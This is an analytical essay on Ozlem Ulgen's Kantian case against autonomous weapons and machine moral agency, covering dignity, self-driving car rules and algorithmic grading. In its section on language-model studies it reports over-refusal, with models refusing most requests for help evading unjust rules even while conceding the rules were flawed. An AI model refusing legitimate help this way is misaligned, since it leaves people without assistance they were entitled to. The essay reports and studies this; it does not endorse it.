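# Ozlem Ulgen's Kantian Ethics for Autonomous Weapons and AI

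## Kant's ideas and how Ulgen reads them

Ozlem Ulgen is an international lawyer who uses Immanuel Kant's (1724–1804) moral philosophy to argue that machines must not replace human moral judgement or treat people as disposable objects. Her most frequent example is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. She argues that these weapons violate human dignity, and she applies similar reasoning to civilian technology such as self-driving cars and algorithms that grade students.

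Ulgen joined the University of Nottingham in September 2021 as Associate Professor in Law. Her university profile lists earlier posts at Birmingham City University, Sheffield and Aberdeen, visiting fellowships at Cambridge, and work as a legal expert for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. She specialises in the regulation of AI and robotics and in international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017) contains her fullest reading of Kant. *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which began as a conference paper in 2016, applies that reading to killing in war. A book chapter, *AI and the Crisis of the Self* (2022), extends it to AI in general.

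In the 2017 article, Ulgen asks how a machine could reason morally, whether anyone should use such technology to end human life, and who is responsible when it does harm. She turns to Kant because she distrusts the usual utilitarian approach. Utilitarians judge an act or policy by the balance of its good and bad results, so they can favour autonomous weapons that cost less or save lives. Kantian rules, as Ulgen presents them, are good to follow in themselves, whatever the expected gain. They also protect everyone, including wrongdoers, unlawful combatants and unjust enemies, which matters in war because the person targeted may well be one of these. In a 2022 article on the University of Nottingham's list of her publications, she continues the dispute with utilitarianism, arguing that values of restraint in warfare are older than it.

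From this starting point, results do not settle whether an autonomous weapon is justified. Ulgen therefore cannot accept such a weapon solely on proof that it kills fewer civilians than a human soldier, and she cannot rest her own case against it on its bad results.

### Four elements from Kant

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant presents the *categorical imperative* as the supreme moral principle, binding on all rational beings regardless of what they want. He words it in several ways, and Ulgen uses two of them. The universal-law version requires people to act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that they could at the same time will as laws for everyone. The humanity version forbids using humanity, in oneself or in another person, merely as a means and not also as an end.

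Philosophers often treat the universal-law version as a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives it four steps: state the maxim, imagine it as a law of nature that everyone follows, check whether such a world is conceivable, and check whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

Kant's best-known example is the lying promise. A man's maxim is to borrow money when he needs it by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. If everyone in need did the same as a matter of natural law, everyone would know it and nobody would believe such promises. People would laugh at them, Kant writes, as "vain pretense". Yet the man's plan works only if a lender believes him. He has to imagine a world in which promising both exists and cannot exist, so his maxim fails at the third step and he must not act on it. A maxim of never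 helping others fails only at the fourth step. A world without help is conceivable, but no rational person could will it, because anyone may come to need help.

Kant contrasts the categorical imperative with *hypothetical imperatives*, which prescribe the means to an end that a person has adopted. He remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth in that each serves its purpose perfectly. A person who gives up the purpose no longer has to follow the instructions, but is still bound by moral commands.

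Ulgen's second element is *autonomy of the will*, the capacity to bind oneself by moral laws that one's own reason gives. This differs from the autonomy of a machine that operates unaided. Ulgen stresses that duty in this sense comes from within, not from outside pressure such as state sanctions. A person may choose only rules that could hold for everyone, and personal motives are acceptable when they fit such a rule. On her account, people gain self-worth by helping to make moral rules and freely accepting that the rules bind them too.

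*Rational agency* comes next, and Ulgen gives it four defining features:

- the capacity to understand and reason, which lets a person set ends and justify actions;
- the capacity to set universal moral rules and be subject to them;
- practical reasoning, which for her includes setting ends that are moral commands;
- the capacity to reflect on oneself and deliberate, weighing options before acting and with a sense of being free to choose.

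Ulgen assembled the list herself from passages in several of Kant's books, and its features overlap. She later compares machines with the list and concludes that they have no will in Kant's sense.

The last element is *human dignity*. Kant holds that everything of value has either a price or a dignity. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but dignity "admits of no equivalent". He also distinguishes relative ends, which have value only because someone wants them, from objective ends, which have worth in themselves and are irreplaceable. Persons are objective ends, and Ulgen infers that wants, hopes and ambitions can never justify treating persons as things to use and discard. In the later texts she separates two sides of dignity, the status that every person has and the respectful treatment that this status requires.

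Kant allows people to make use of one another, but not to use someone *merely* as a means, a tool for others' purposes, without regard for their worth as a person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of transport. The passenger does nothing wrong by paying a fare the driver has agreed to.

### What Ulgen adds

Ulgen adds to Kant's universal-law test by requiring that a rule everyone could follow also be "inherently desirable, doable, and valuable" and "fundamentally beneficial to humankind". She explains "doable" using the philosopher Onora O'Neill's two requirements: others must be able to follow the rule in thought, so that it makes sense to them, and the rule must guide action by recommending or warning against something.

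Ulgen's first illustration is the duty not to harm others, which protects body and mind. People need to be free from harm to live and function, and they don't normally need to harm others to exist. But she makes exceptions for war, emergencies, medical treatment and self-defence. This causes a difficulty for her later article on dignity, where she argues that autonomous weapons diminish the duty not to harm. She needs to explain why the exception for war covers a rifle but not an autonomous weapon.

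If each person judges alone whether a maxim could be a universal law, almost any private conviction might pass for a moral rule. To prevent this, Ulgen also adopts the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard's requirement that moral rules be "public and shareable", and she gives other people's reasoning the same weight as one's own. This is a sensible guard against self-deception, but it blurs the difference between a rule that everyone *could* accept and one that people *have* accepted. The borrower in Kant's example can find out that his maxim fails without consulting anyone, and it would still fail if a room full of borrowers approved of it. Ulgen relies on the looser sense, actual acceptance, when she describes the UN discussions on autonomous weapons as a process of universalisation. Those discussions can show which rules states will agree to, but whether the rules pass Kant's test is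 a separate question.

### Where the reading departs from Kant

Ulgen departs furthest from Kant in her treatment of stealing. She begins with a personal belief that stealing is wrong and finds that it can become a universal rule, because if stealing were morally correct there would be distrust, unpredictability and insecure ownership. These are bad consequences, but Kant's test is whether the maxim can survive being made universal. In his example of the lying promise, the loss of trust matters only because it makes the borrower's own plan impossible. He also warns that a ban on lying promises would be merely prudent advice if it rested on the liar's fear of losing credit. This warning does not fit Ulgen's argument exactly, because she is concerned with everyone's welfare rather than the thief's, but her argument still depends on consequences.

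The argument also contains a logical slip. Showing that "do not steal" could be a universal rule proves only that not stealing is permissible. To establish a duty not to steal, one has to show that the thief's maxim fails the same test.

Both faults can be repaired, so the prohibition on stealing still holds. A thief who takes something to have it as his own relies on other people respecting possession, and universal theft would remove that respect. Ulgen comes close to this argument when she mentions not knowing "what belongs to us". Kant argues more directly from the humanity version, saying that those who attack other people's property use them merely as means.

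Ulgen's use of the benefit test elsewhere is weaker. She argues that rules machines would generate for themselves could not be universal, because they are unpredictable and might cause unemployment and inequality. A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that if benefit to humankind decides which rules qualify, any lives these weapons save must count too. Ulgen would then have to weigh harms against benefits, which she turned to Kant to avoid.

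Ulgen also describes hypothetical imperatives as resting on subjective desires "without any constraints". The link with desire has some basis in Kant, who says that relative ends, which get their worth from what someone wants, are the ground of hypothetical imperatives. But she is wrong about the lack of constraint, because a hypothetical imperative requires anyone who wills an end to also will, if rational, the indispensable means within their power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, willing an end also means committing oneself to it, not just desiring it. The mistake matters when Ulgen likens a machine that makes its own rules to a "machine free will" without limits, similar to hypothetical imperatives. Kant's example of the poisoner's instructions would have served her better, because it shows that reasoning can be flawless about means without addressing whether the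 end is good.

Finally, Ulgen treats relative ends as lesser values that must give way to dignity, and later classes killing a target in the hope of preventing harm to others as pursuing a relative end. But for Kant, nearly everything people set out to bring about is a relative end. Most of these ends are innocent, and dignity limits how people may pursue them. Kant also counts helping others as a duty, so protecting people from attack is hard to dismiss as a mere want. To establish that the killing is wrong, Ulgen has to show that it treats the person killed merely as a means, not just that its purpose is a relative end.

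### People without full rational capacity

If dignity rests on reason, it may seem to exclude anyone who cannot reason well. Ulgen raises this objection and lists children, mentally disabled people, wrongdoers and the dead as those who might be excluded. Other Kantians face it too. In *The dignity approach to human rights and the impaired autonomy objection*, Caranti discusses the charge that basing human rights on the capacity for moral behaviour would deny them to people who temporarily or permanently lack rational capacity.

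Her main reply is that dignity depends on the *capacity* for rational conduct, not on its exercise. This works well for wrongdoers, since a murderer who failed to reason and follow moral rules still has the capacity to do so, and keeps the dignity that goes with it. It also works for people who are asleep and, with a little more argument, for children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that infants almost always have a moral nature, though an undeveloped one, and virtually all people with Down syndrome or autism also have the basic capacities. But some human beings may lack even these, and the reply does not help them. The entry's examples include babies born with anencephaly, in whom most of the brain is missing, and people in a persistent vegetative state.

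Ulgen's second reply is that other people's capacity to make rules protecting the vulnerable is itself an expression of human dignity. This gives rational agents a reason to protect people with the most severe disabilities, but the dignity it describes belongs to the protectors. In 2017 she explained Kant's rules against cruelty to animals and the wanton destruction of buildings in much the same way, as upholding the dignity of the person who refrains. She surely does not want to put severely disabled people in the same category as animals and buildings. The reply also fits badly with what she insists on against the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that worth is innate in each human being and does not depend on recognition by a state or community.

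Kantians have other answers, but each needs a premise that Ulgen does not supply. Some accept that a few human beings lack this status and argue for duties of kindness and caution towards them, partly because nobody can be certain who lacks the capacity. Patrick Kain argues that, on Kant's own biology and psychology, every human being has the features that matter. Korsgaard now extends the status of an end to all animals. *¿Solo los humanos racionales poseen dignidad?* ("Do only rational humans have dignity?") examines Kant's texts and proposes that all humans have dignity, though it grants that many of his arguments seem to concern only rational subjects.

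The gap hardly weakens her argument about soldiers, who plainly have the capacities she describes. But weapons also kill civilians, some of whom may never have been able to reason. International humanitarian law protects those civilians whether or not they can reason. Ulgen wants dignity to cover them too, so she has to rely on the claim that every human being has innate worth, which she asserts more often than she derives it from Kant.

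## Can a machine make or follow moral rules?

Ulgen says that machines can neither make nor follow moral rules in Kant's sense. A machine can run on rules people chose for it, and it can develop patterns of behaviour from its own data. But she denies that this makes it a moral agent, which acts for moral reasons and is responsible for the result. The duty to apply the categorical imperative therefore falls on the people who design, test, deploy and use the machine.

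### Human will and machine will

Machine-learning systems develop internal rules from stored examples. Ulgen accepts that this may resemble a "machine will" but argues that it falls short of autonomy of the will. In her view, a machine has no sense of freedom, self-worth or dignity, and attaches no value to them. Moral dilemmas do not trouble it, so it never deliberates about them. It cannot question a rule, and it breaks one only if it malfunctions or is badly programmed. The human will, by contrast, develops from character and experience and can cope with situations that no rule anticipated.

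Ulgen discusses a borderline case in which autonomous weapons operating in a swarm might develop shared principles for avoiding collisions, a little like a community that binds itself by common laws. She does not count this as autonomy of the will, because the principles only coordinate machines with one another and leave out the people affected.

Ulgen therefore argues that trust concerns the claims and actions of people. When people say they trust a machine, they mean that it is reliable, meaning that it performs its task with no errors or acceptably few. Trust in the full sense applies to the people who build and use the machine. The distinction is useful in practice because a hospital can have excellent evidence that a device works but no reason to trust its maker with patients' data.

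Ulgen also contrasts calculation with judgement. She says machines are better than people at sorting data and at repetitive work, such as clearing mines and detecting improvised explosives, but cannot assess a situation and pull back at the last minute, as a soldier can.

Ulgen bases human dignity on the capacity for reason, so she considers whether a machine's potential for rational thought might count in the same way. She replies that this would be a low threshold, which raises concerns about predictability. This reply needs more support, because people are unpredictable too, and she does not think less of their agency for it. A better reply would be that a murderer already has the capacity to reason morally, while a machine that might one day acquire that capacity does not yet have it.

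### Judgement when no rule is at hand

In her 2022 chapter, Ulgen draws on Kant's distinction between two kinds of judgement. In *determinant* judgement, a person already has a rule and recognises that a particular case falls under it, as when someone knows that a physical assault is wrong and unlawful. In *reflective* judgement, the person has only the particular case and must find the rule. She argues that reflective judgement separates people from machines.

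Ulgen's main example is a state official's sworn affidavit. The official lists legal and ethical requirements that prisons must satisfy, and concludes that a defendant, if imprisoned, would not suffer inhumane, degrading or life-threatening treatment. The requirements do apply to prisons, but the conclusion does not follow, because the affidavit contains no evidence of how prisons carry them out, either in general or in the prison where this defendant would go. Ulgen calls the affidavit worthless and says an algorithm could have produced the same list. The official or the judge has to consider what would actually happen to this defendant. Ulgen says no algorithm can do this, because no universal rule exists in advance for it to rely on.

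The example shows that a checklist cannot replace an assessment, but it is weaker evidence of a gap between people and machines. A person swore the affidavit, which was bad because it lacked information such as inspection reports and prisoners' complaints. A judge without that information could not make the assessment either. The general rule that states must not treat prisoners inhumanely is also already known. On Kant's definitions, deciding whether a given prison breaks that rule is largely a hard case of determinant judgement. Kant thought that applying a known rule takes a skill that further rules cannot supply, since each further rule would also need applying. That point would have supported Ulgen's argument better, because it covers ordinary cases as well as new ones.

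Her shorter example comes closer to supporting her argument. In it, an automated system rejects an application for a health test because some information is missing or unclear. A human official can consider how much the gap matters and may decide that it doesn't.

### Rules that machines generate

Ulgen distinguishes two ways a machine can get its rules. In a *fully autonomous* approach, people do the initial design and programming, and the machine then generates its own rules and conduct from its data and experience. In a *human-machine* approach, people create, adjust and control the rules together with the machine. Warehouse robots are one example, and remotely controlled weapons, where a person decides when to attack or abort, are another. Some dangers remain even with human involvement, because communication links can fail and hackers can insert their own rules. Ulgen sees these dangers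 as a good reason to restrict machines to set tasks and controlled settings, where people can contain any harm.

She rejects the fully autonomous approach partly because, in her view, an unpredictable process cannot produce universal rules.

This does not follow, because Kant's test applies to a maxim and not to the process that produced it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which translates the universal-law formula into formal logic, applies the test to a specific agent's statement of the form "I will do this, for this purpose". A rule to return lost property passes or fails the same way whether someone learned it from a strict parent or from a novel. Similarly, if a driving system learned from its data to slow down near schools, people could still will that every driver do so.

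Two other arguments would serve Ulgen better. The first builds on her requirement that moral rules be public and shareable. A neural network may steer a car well even though nobody can state the rule it follows, and people cannot examine or share a rule they cannot state. This is an objection only to opacity, so it would not apply to a system whose learned rules engineers could extract and publish.

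The other argument tests the maxim of whoever deploys the machine. Suppose a company's maxim is "I will release a machine whose behaviour towards strangers I cannot foresee, to save labour costs". Anyone who wills this as a law for everyone also wills to be one of the strangers, which is hard to reconcile with the safety that any rational person needs to pursue their ends. This argument rules out reckless deployment but not machine learning as such, so the verdict depends on how unpredictable the machine is and what safeguards surround it.

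Ulgen's phrase "machine free will" also conflicts with her statement in the same article that a machine has no will of its own. Her quotation marks suggest that she means the phrase metaphorically, which makes the contradiction less serious. But a metaphorical will cannot support her comparison with hypothetical imperatives, because these apply to someone who has adopted an end. If a machine wills nothing, it has no maxims, and Kant's test does not apply to its rules. It would be more consistent to say that a machine's rules have no moral standing until a person adopts them and takes responsibility for them.

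### What designers owe people

Ulgen finds a model in the guidelines that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published in June 2017. Rule 7 gives the protection of human life top priority. As far as the technology allows, engineers must program cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Ulgen describes the priority for human life as a categorical imperative that people set for the technology. Strictly speaking, the obligation falls on the engineers rather than the car, and they act wrongly if they leave the rule out.

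Rule 9 also shows why popular approval cannot replace Kant's test. In a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Kim and Schönecker, Ava Thomas Wright discusses an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Most would generally spare the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the overweight and higher-status people over lower-status people. Wright argues that a car programmed with such preferences about status, gender and body type would be an immoral machine, because it would not respect people as equals.

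The rule against discrimination doesn't settle whom a car should protect when someone must be hurt. In 2022 Ulgen asked that buyers be fully told, before purchase, how a system will distribute harm, and noted that some carmakers had already said they would put the driver first. Telling buyers respects them because they can choose another car, but designers owe pedestrians more than disclosure because pedestrians don't get that choice.

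Ulgen suggests that companion robots, which talk to elderly people and help them keep in touch with relatives and doctors, should not have complete control over a person's life, and that robots in general may need to be unable to deceive or manipulate people. The humanity version of the categorical imperative directly supports the limit on deception and manipulation, since deception bypasses a person's reason.

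Ulgen also defends a right to refuse automated decisions. She argues that people who do not want to use AI must have an alternative and be able to opt out before or during use. She relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a Council of Europe convention, and lists related rights to get an explanation, have a human intervene and contest the result.

Exam grading shows what these demands involve. In 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic prevented students in the UK and Europe from sitting exams they needed for university. Algorithms instead set their grades from past student performance and averages, and produced anomalies and unfair results. Norway's data protection authority claimed that the International Baccalaureate Organisation had not processed grades fairly, accurately and transparently, and asked it to correct them. On Ulgen's principles, each student should have been told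 that an algorithm would set the grade and how it worked, and been able to have a person judge the case.

A better algorithm could have removed much of the error and bias, so Ulgen's Kantian objection cannot depend on those flaws. She says the algorithms reduced students to "mere statistics" without human judgement. That complaint holds even when a predicted grade is right, because nobody assessed what the student could do. It is less convincing against software that marks a student's own answers. There she would have to show that students are owed a human marker, which is easier to argue for an essay than for a multiple-choice test.

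Bail scoring shows a limit of the right to refuse. Some US judges use an algorithm's risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted such algorithms as a replacement for cash bail, withdrew its support in 2020 because the algorithms perpetuate racial inequities. A right like the one in the GDPR might not help the defendant, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing and here a judge still decides. Ulgen recognises the underlying problem as *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over one's own judgement. Keeping a person in the process therefore meets her standard only if that person is able and willing to overrule the score.

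### Other Kantians on machine morality

Several Kantians agree with Ulgen that machines are not moral agents. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) give three reasons. First, a machine's good conduct conforms to duty but is not done from duty, like that of Kant's merchant, who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business. Second, the machine's rules are hypothetical imperatives, which programmers choose to please users. Third, the machine has no freedom to do otherwise. Manna and Nath are responding to the philosopher Thomas Powers, who proposed in 2006 that a rule-based ethics suits machines because computers can process rules and have no weakness of will.

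Manna and Nath's argument about hypothetical imperatives is doubtful. They point to the if-then form of a program's commands, but "if someone is drowning, help" has the same form and does not depend on what the rescuer wants. Parts of their conclusion also closely match the wording of Ulgen's 2017 article, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the same view.

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker make a more careful case in the collection that includes Wright's chapter. They take Kantian autonomy to mean making the moral law binding on oneself, and they imagine robots with human-level general intelligence. If such a robot followed practical reason automatically, as Kant supposed God would, it would lack free will. If it could stray from reason, as people do, it would also need moral feelings such as conscience and self-respect, through which duty affects a person. Either way,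 they argue, its rules would ultimately come from what Kant calls an "alien hand". They add that people may prevent robots from becoming moral agents, as long as they do so with respect for human life and its rational nature.

The "alien hand" of a machine's programmers is weaker evidence against machine autonomy than it seems. Genes and upbringing shape people too, yet Kant does not conclude that people lack autonomy. He says they learn that they are free by being aware that the moral law binds them. To rule out machine agency for good, a Kantian has to show that a machine could never have this awareness, and the fact that it was programmed is not enough to show that.

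Kant's criterion for moral agency is reason rather than being human. Whyman, in *Could an AI follow the moral law?*, argues that this allows for AI agency, and even for an AI that is a superior moral agent because no animal desire interferes with its reasoning. He therefore prefers the philosopher Mary Midgley, who held that human reason evolved to fit human purposes and cannot be separated from animal life. Ulgen calls her own ethics "human-centric", but as long as she relies on Kant, she cannot exclude a machine simply for not being human.

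Others accept that machines lack moral agency but argue that they can still be designed on Kantian principles. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, compares an AI system to a child who tells the truth because a parent insists on it. The child acts well without yet being a full moral agent. Sanwoolu proposes that AI systems form maxims and apply the universal-law test to them. This would constrain the systems' behaviour without making them accountable.

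Such a system would have to identify which facts matter in a particular case. Sanwoolu suggests that the *transformer*, the network design behind current language models, can serve as judgement because it interprets each word in the context of the others. It can tell the "lies" in "Speak no lies" from the "lies" in "He lies down". But distinguishing the senses of a word is much easier than recognising that a promise is not binding because it was made under threat.

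Sanwoolu also asked Google's Gemini model to assess a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini stated a maxim and rejected it because universal use of inefficient appliances would deplete resources and harm the environment. Sanwoolu objects to similar reasoning in a later answer because it relies on consequences, while Kant looks for a contradiction in what the person wills. Ulgen's argument about stealing has the same weakness.

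Wright's approach avoids the question of motive. Kant separates duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not. Wright argues that engineers should build machines around duties of right, and that a legitimate public authority should settle conflicts between those duties. Enforcement concerns outward conduct, so a machine could comply without having a will. This fits Ulgen's division of responsibility, in which people make the rules in public and answer for them, and the machine carries them out.

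### What recent language models can do

Ulgen makes behavioural claims, that machines cannot weigh a new situation, hold back or question a rule, and philosophical claims, that they have no freedom or sense of worth. Experiments can test the behavioural claims, and researchers have recently run many on language models. These experiments test written answers rather than weapons that act on sensor data, but they are relevant to her general statements about AI.

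The evidence on weighing new situations is mixed, and it has become less favourable to Ulgen's view. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) hid morally relevant facts among irrelevant details in new scenarios, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Adding irrelevant material changed how many features eight models listed, but had much less effect on the moral content of their answers.

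Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written marking schemes for moral dilemmas. In open-ended answers, three leading models had covered only about 70% of the philosophers' points, by weight. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes themselves, they covered between 84% and 89%. Four much smaller models scored almost as well on this task, with 81% to 86%, but their open-ended answers covered only 53% to 58%. Listing considerations therefore seems easier than using them in an answer. Zhu and Lazar say that marking schemes demonstrate knowledge, while open answers test the ability to organise it into a reasonable judgement. They also cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

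Models can refuse requests, at least in conversation, and often refuse too much. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 model configurations with requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or that allowed a justified exception. One such rule was a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, yet in 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience.

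This undercuts Ulgen's claim that a machine cannot question a rule unless it malfunctions, but it gives some support to the narrower claim that questioning a rule often doesn't change what the machine does. However, the study concerns rules imposed on users, not the rules that govern the model itself. Pattison and colleagues link the refusals to safety training, so the pattern may reflect how companies train their models more than what the models can do.

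Better scores would not refute the philosophical claims. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). A model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments of its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, and concludes that they lack moral competence in the strong sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

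Low scores would not prove Ulgen right either, since people who reason badly still have a will. Kant thought that people can never be certain they have acted from duty, because self-love may have been the real motive. Good conduct therefore cannot establish the motive in a person, let alone in a machine. Ulgen's denial that machines have freedom or a sense of worth thus rests on her account of what a will is. It does not depend on the claims about behaviour, which later systems have partly made out of date.

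## The argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity

Ulgen argues that autonomous weapons would violate the dignity of the people they killed even if they attacked only lawful targets. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, show why opponents of these weapons might want such an argument. Campaigners often object that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which implies that the weapons would become acceptable once they could.

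### The argument from ends

Ulgen gives her main argument in a few sentences of the 2017 article. It has four steps:

1. Persons have dignity, which makes them objective ends.
2. Killing a target in the hope of preventing harm to others serves only a relative end.
3. A relative end may not override an objective end.
4. Killing a target for this purpose therefore violates human dignity.

Ulgen adds that such a killing may be reckless if nobody considers the alternatives and consequences. She expects utilitarians to answer that the deaths prevented can outweigh the death caused, and replies that counting lives this way treats the people sacrificed as mere objects.

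Ulgen makes an exception for systems that can only track and identify a human target. This fits her premises, because such a system kills nobody. But suppose it passes the target's position to a soldier, who shoots the target. The soldier kills for the same purpose, so by step 4 he violates the target's dignity just as the users of an autonomous weapon would. Ulgen evidently thinks it matters that a human being does the killing, but she doesn't include this in any of her four steps.

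### Status and respectful treatment

In her article on dignity, Ulgen argues that autonomous weapons violate dignity in both senses she takes from Kant: as a status that carries rights and duties, and as respectful treatment.

Under the heading of status, Ulgen argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons and diminish the duty not to harm others. Her equality argument is that people who use the weapons escape physical danger while their targets face more of it. She also points to suffering and humiliation, giving the example of Hellfire missiles that burn their victims, and to the psychological harm to civilians from a constant threat of attack. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey summarises the 2016 version of the paper in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018).

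Under the heading of respectful treatment, Ulgen argues that replacing human combatants with autonomous weapons debases human life and treats people as "disposable inanimate objects" (quoted by Sharkey).

In the 2017 article, Ulgen connects the two ideas through what she calls a "hierarchy of human dignity". She writes that an army that replaces a soldier with a machine preserves the soldier's dignity and elevates it above the target's. She considers protecting one's own side at all costs selfish, and therefore also a relative end. Commanders, programmers, engineers and remote pilots are spared the moral decision to kill another human being and do not witness the consequences.

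Remote pilots appear in that list because Ulgen uses the term "autonomous weapon" broadly. In the abstract of Ulgen's 2020 article, the term includes "semi-autonomous" weapons such as remotely controlled drones. The usual definition, which Christof Heyns also uses in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), excludes such drones.

### One target, three killings

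An example can show what the argument objects to. An enemy gunner, who is a lawful target, is guarding a bridge. In one version, a soldier shoots him at close range. In another, a pilot thousands of kilometres away kills him with a drone. In a third, a commander activates an autonomous weapon that searches the area for enemy soldiers, and an hour later it finds the gunner and kills him. In all three, he dies at once and nobody else is hurt.

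| | Soldier | Drone pilot | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person killed is an objective end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The purpose is to prevent harm to others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker shares the physical risk | Yes | No | No |
| Someone decides to kill this particular man | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone can hold back at the last moment | Yes | Yes | No |

Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, says that anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity needs to identify a property that all these weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. He says supporters of such a ban have struggled to agree on one.

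Of the critics discussed here, Sharkey addresses Ulgen by name, while the others mostly criticize the dignity argument in general. Patrick Lin wrote before Ulgen's papers appeared, and neither Kahn nor Ariadna Pop mentions her, so their objections apply to her only where she makes the claims they criticize.

### The purpose of the killing

The four-step argument applies equally to all three killings, because the gunner is an objective end whoever kills him and the purpose is the same each time. If the argument rules out the autonomous weapon, it also rules out the soldier's rifle and all other killing in war that aims to prevent harm, although Kant allows some wars. Ulgen does not seem to want this result, since she exempts warfare from the duty not to harm, but that exemption covers the autonomous weapon as well as the rifle.

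Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, makes a similar objection in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that gives her own views. She argues that if dignity comes from the ability to make self-determined choices, then any force that harms a person's agency violates it, so a conventional missile violates dignity as much as an autonomous weapon does.

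This objection defeats the claim that a weapon violates dignity simply by ending a rational being's life, but it is less effective against the claim about respectful treatment. Pop notes that Kantian autonomy is more than freedom of choice, but her objection relies on freedom of choice. Kant's rule concerns how one person treats another. A court can take away most of a murderer's choices by imprisoning him without treating him as a thing.

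Ulgen therefore has to show that the killing wrongs the gunner, but the phrase "merely as a means" does not quite describe it. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) compares two bombers. One kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, and so uses their deaths. The other bombs a munitions factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die, but his plan would work just as well if no civilians were there. By the same test, the soldier removes the gunner as an obstacle rather than using him, because a surrender would serve the soldier equally well. If the killing wrongs the gunner, it does so by violating the other half of Kant's formula, which requires people always to treat one another also as ends.

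### Unequal risk and suffering

The soldier faces a physical risk that the drone pilot and the commander do not, so an objection based on risk applies to drones as much as to autonomous weapons. Ulgen can accept this, since her article covers both. But soldiers could kill from a safe distance before either weapon existed. Leveringhaus points to NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war, when pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. A soldier who ambushes the gunner from behind may also face little risk. If unequal risk violates dignity, these attacks violate it too.

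The phrase "hierarchy of human dignity" is also a problem because dignity in Kant's sense does not come in degrees, so no weapon can elevate one person's dignity above another's. Sharkey discusses a similar puzzle about concentration camps, where people say that guards robbed prisoners of their dignity even though nobody can take dignity away. The usual solution is to separate the dignity that every human being has from other kinds that vary with standing or treatment. Ulgen could similarly say that the hierarchy lies in how armies treat people, not in what people are worth.

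Ulgen would then have to show that protecting one's own soldiers treats the enemy as inferior, and it need not. Body armour lowers a soldier's risk without demeaning anyone. The soldiers are objective ends too, so a commander who cares about dignity has a reason to keep them out of danger. Ulgen's complaint is stronger where an army protects its soldiers "at all costs", for example by moving the danger onto civilians, because that army does treat some lives as counting for less. But an army could do that without autonomous weapons, through careless artillery fire, and in the example no civilian is in danger.

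Her points about suffering have the same limitation, since a human pilot can fire a Hellfire missile from a drone and an autonomous weapon might carry a rifle. In *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin asks what is so undignified about a machine that hits its target more cleanly than a human shooter would.

In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher links dignity closely to basic human rights. As Sharkey reports his view, only individuals have dignity, and it gives them rights not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means, as well as rights to some freedom of action, help in severe need and a minimum quality of life. He thinks the weapons chiefly threaten civilians' dignity, because soldiers know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. That is doubtful for conscripts,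 but a conscript at the bridge would have the same complaint about all three killings.

Birnbacher agrees with part of Ulgen's case. Civilians may live in dread of unpredictable, inscrutable weapons that only one side has, and he accepts that this mental pain can be severe enough to violate their dignity. Sharkey points out that drones and remotely controlled missiles can also cause such pain.

He rejects the idea that letting machines make life-and-death decisions is demeaning in itself. He suspects that people who say so are ascribing dignity to the human species. Sharkey gives a good reply, which she credits to a reviewer of her paper. Each decision handed to a machine might wrong the individual it kills, so the objection need not rely on the dignity of the species. This still leaves open what the wrong to that individual is.

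### Respect for the person killed

The charge that autonomous weapons treat people as disposable objects is the most promising part of Ulgen's case, because it could apply only to the third killing. Pop quotes Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, who likewise says that "death by algorithm" treats people like "pests or objects". Kahn illustrates this with a derelict university building full of disease-carrying vermin. Few people would mind if the university sent an autonomous robot to kill the vermin, but many would object to using the same method against human beings, however accurate the robot was, because it seems to express contempt.

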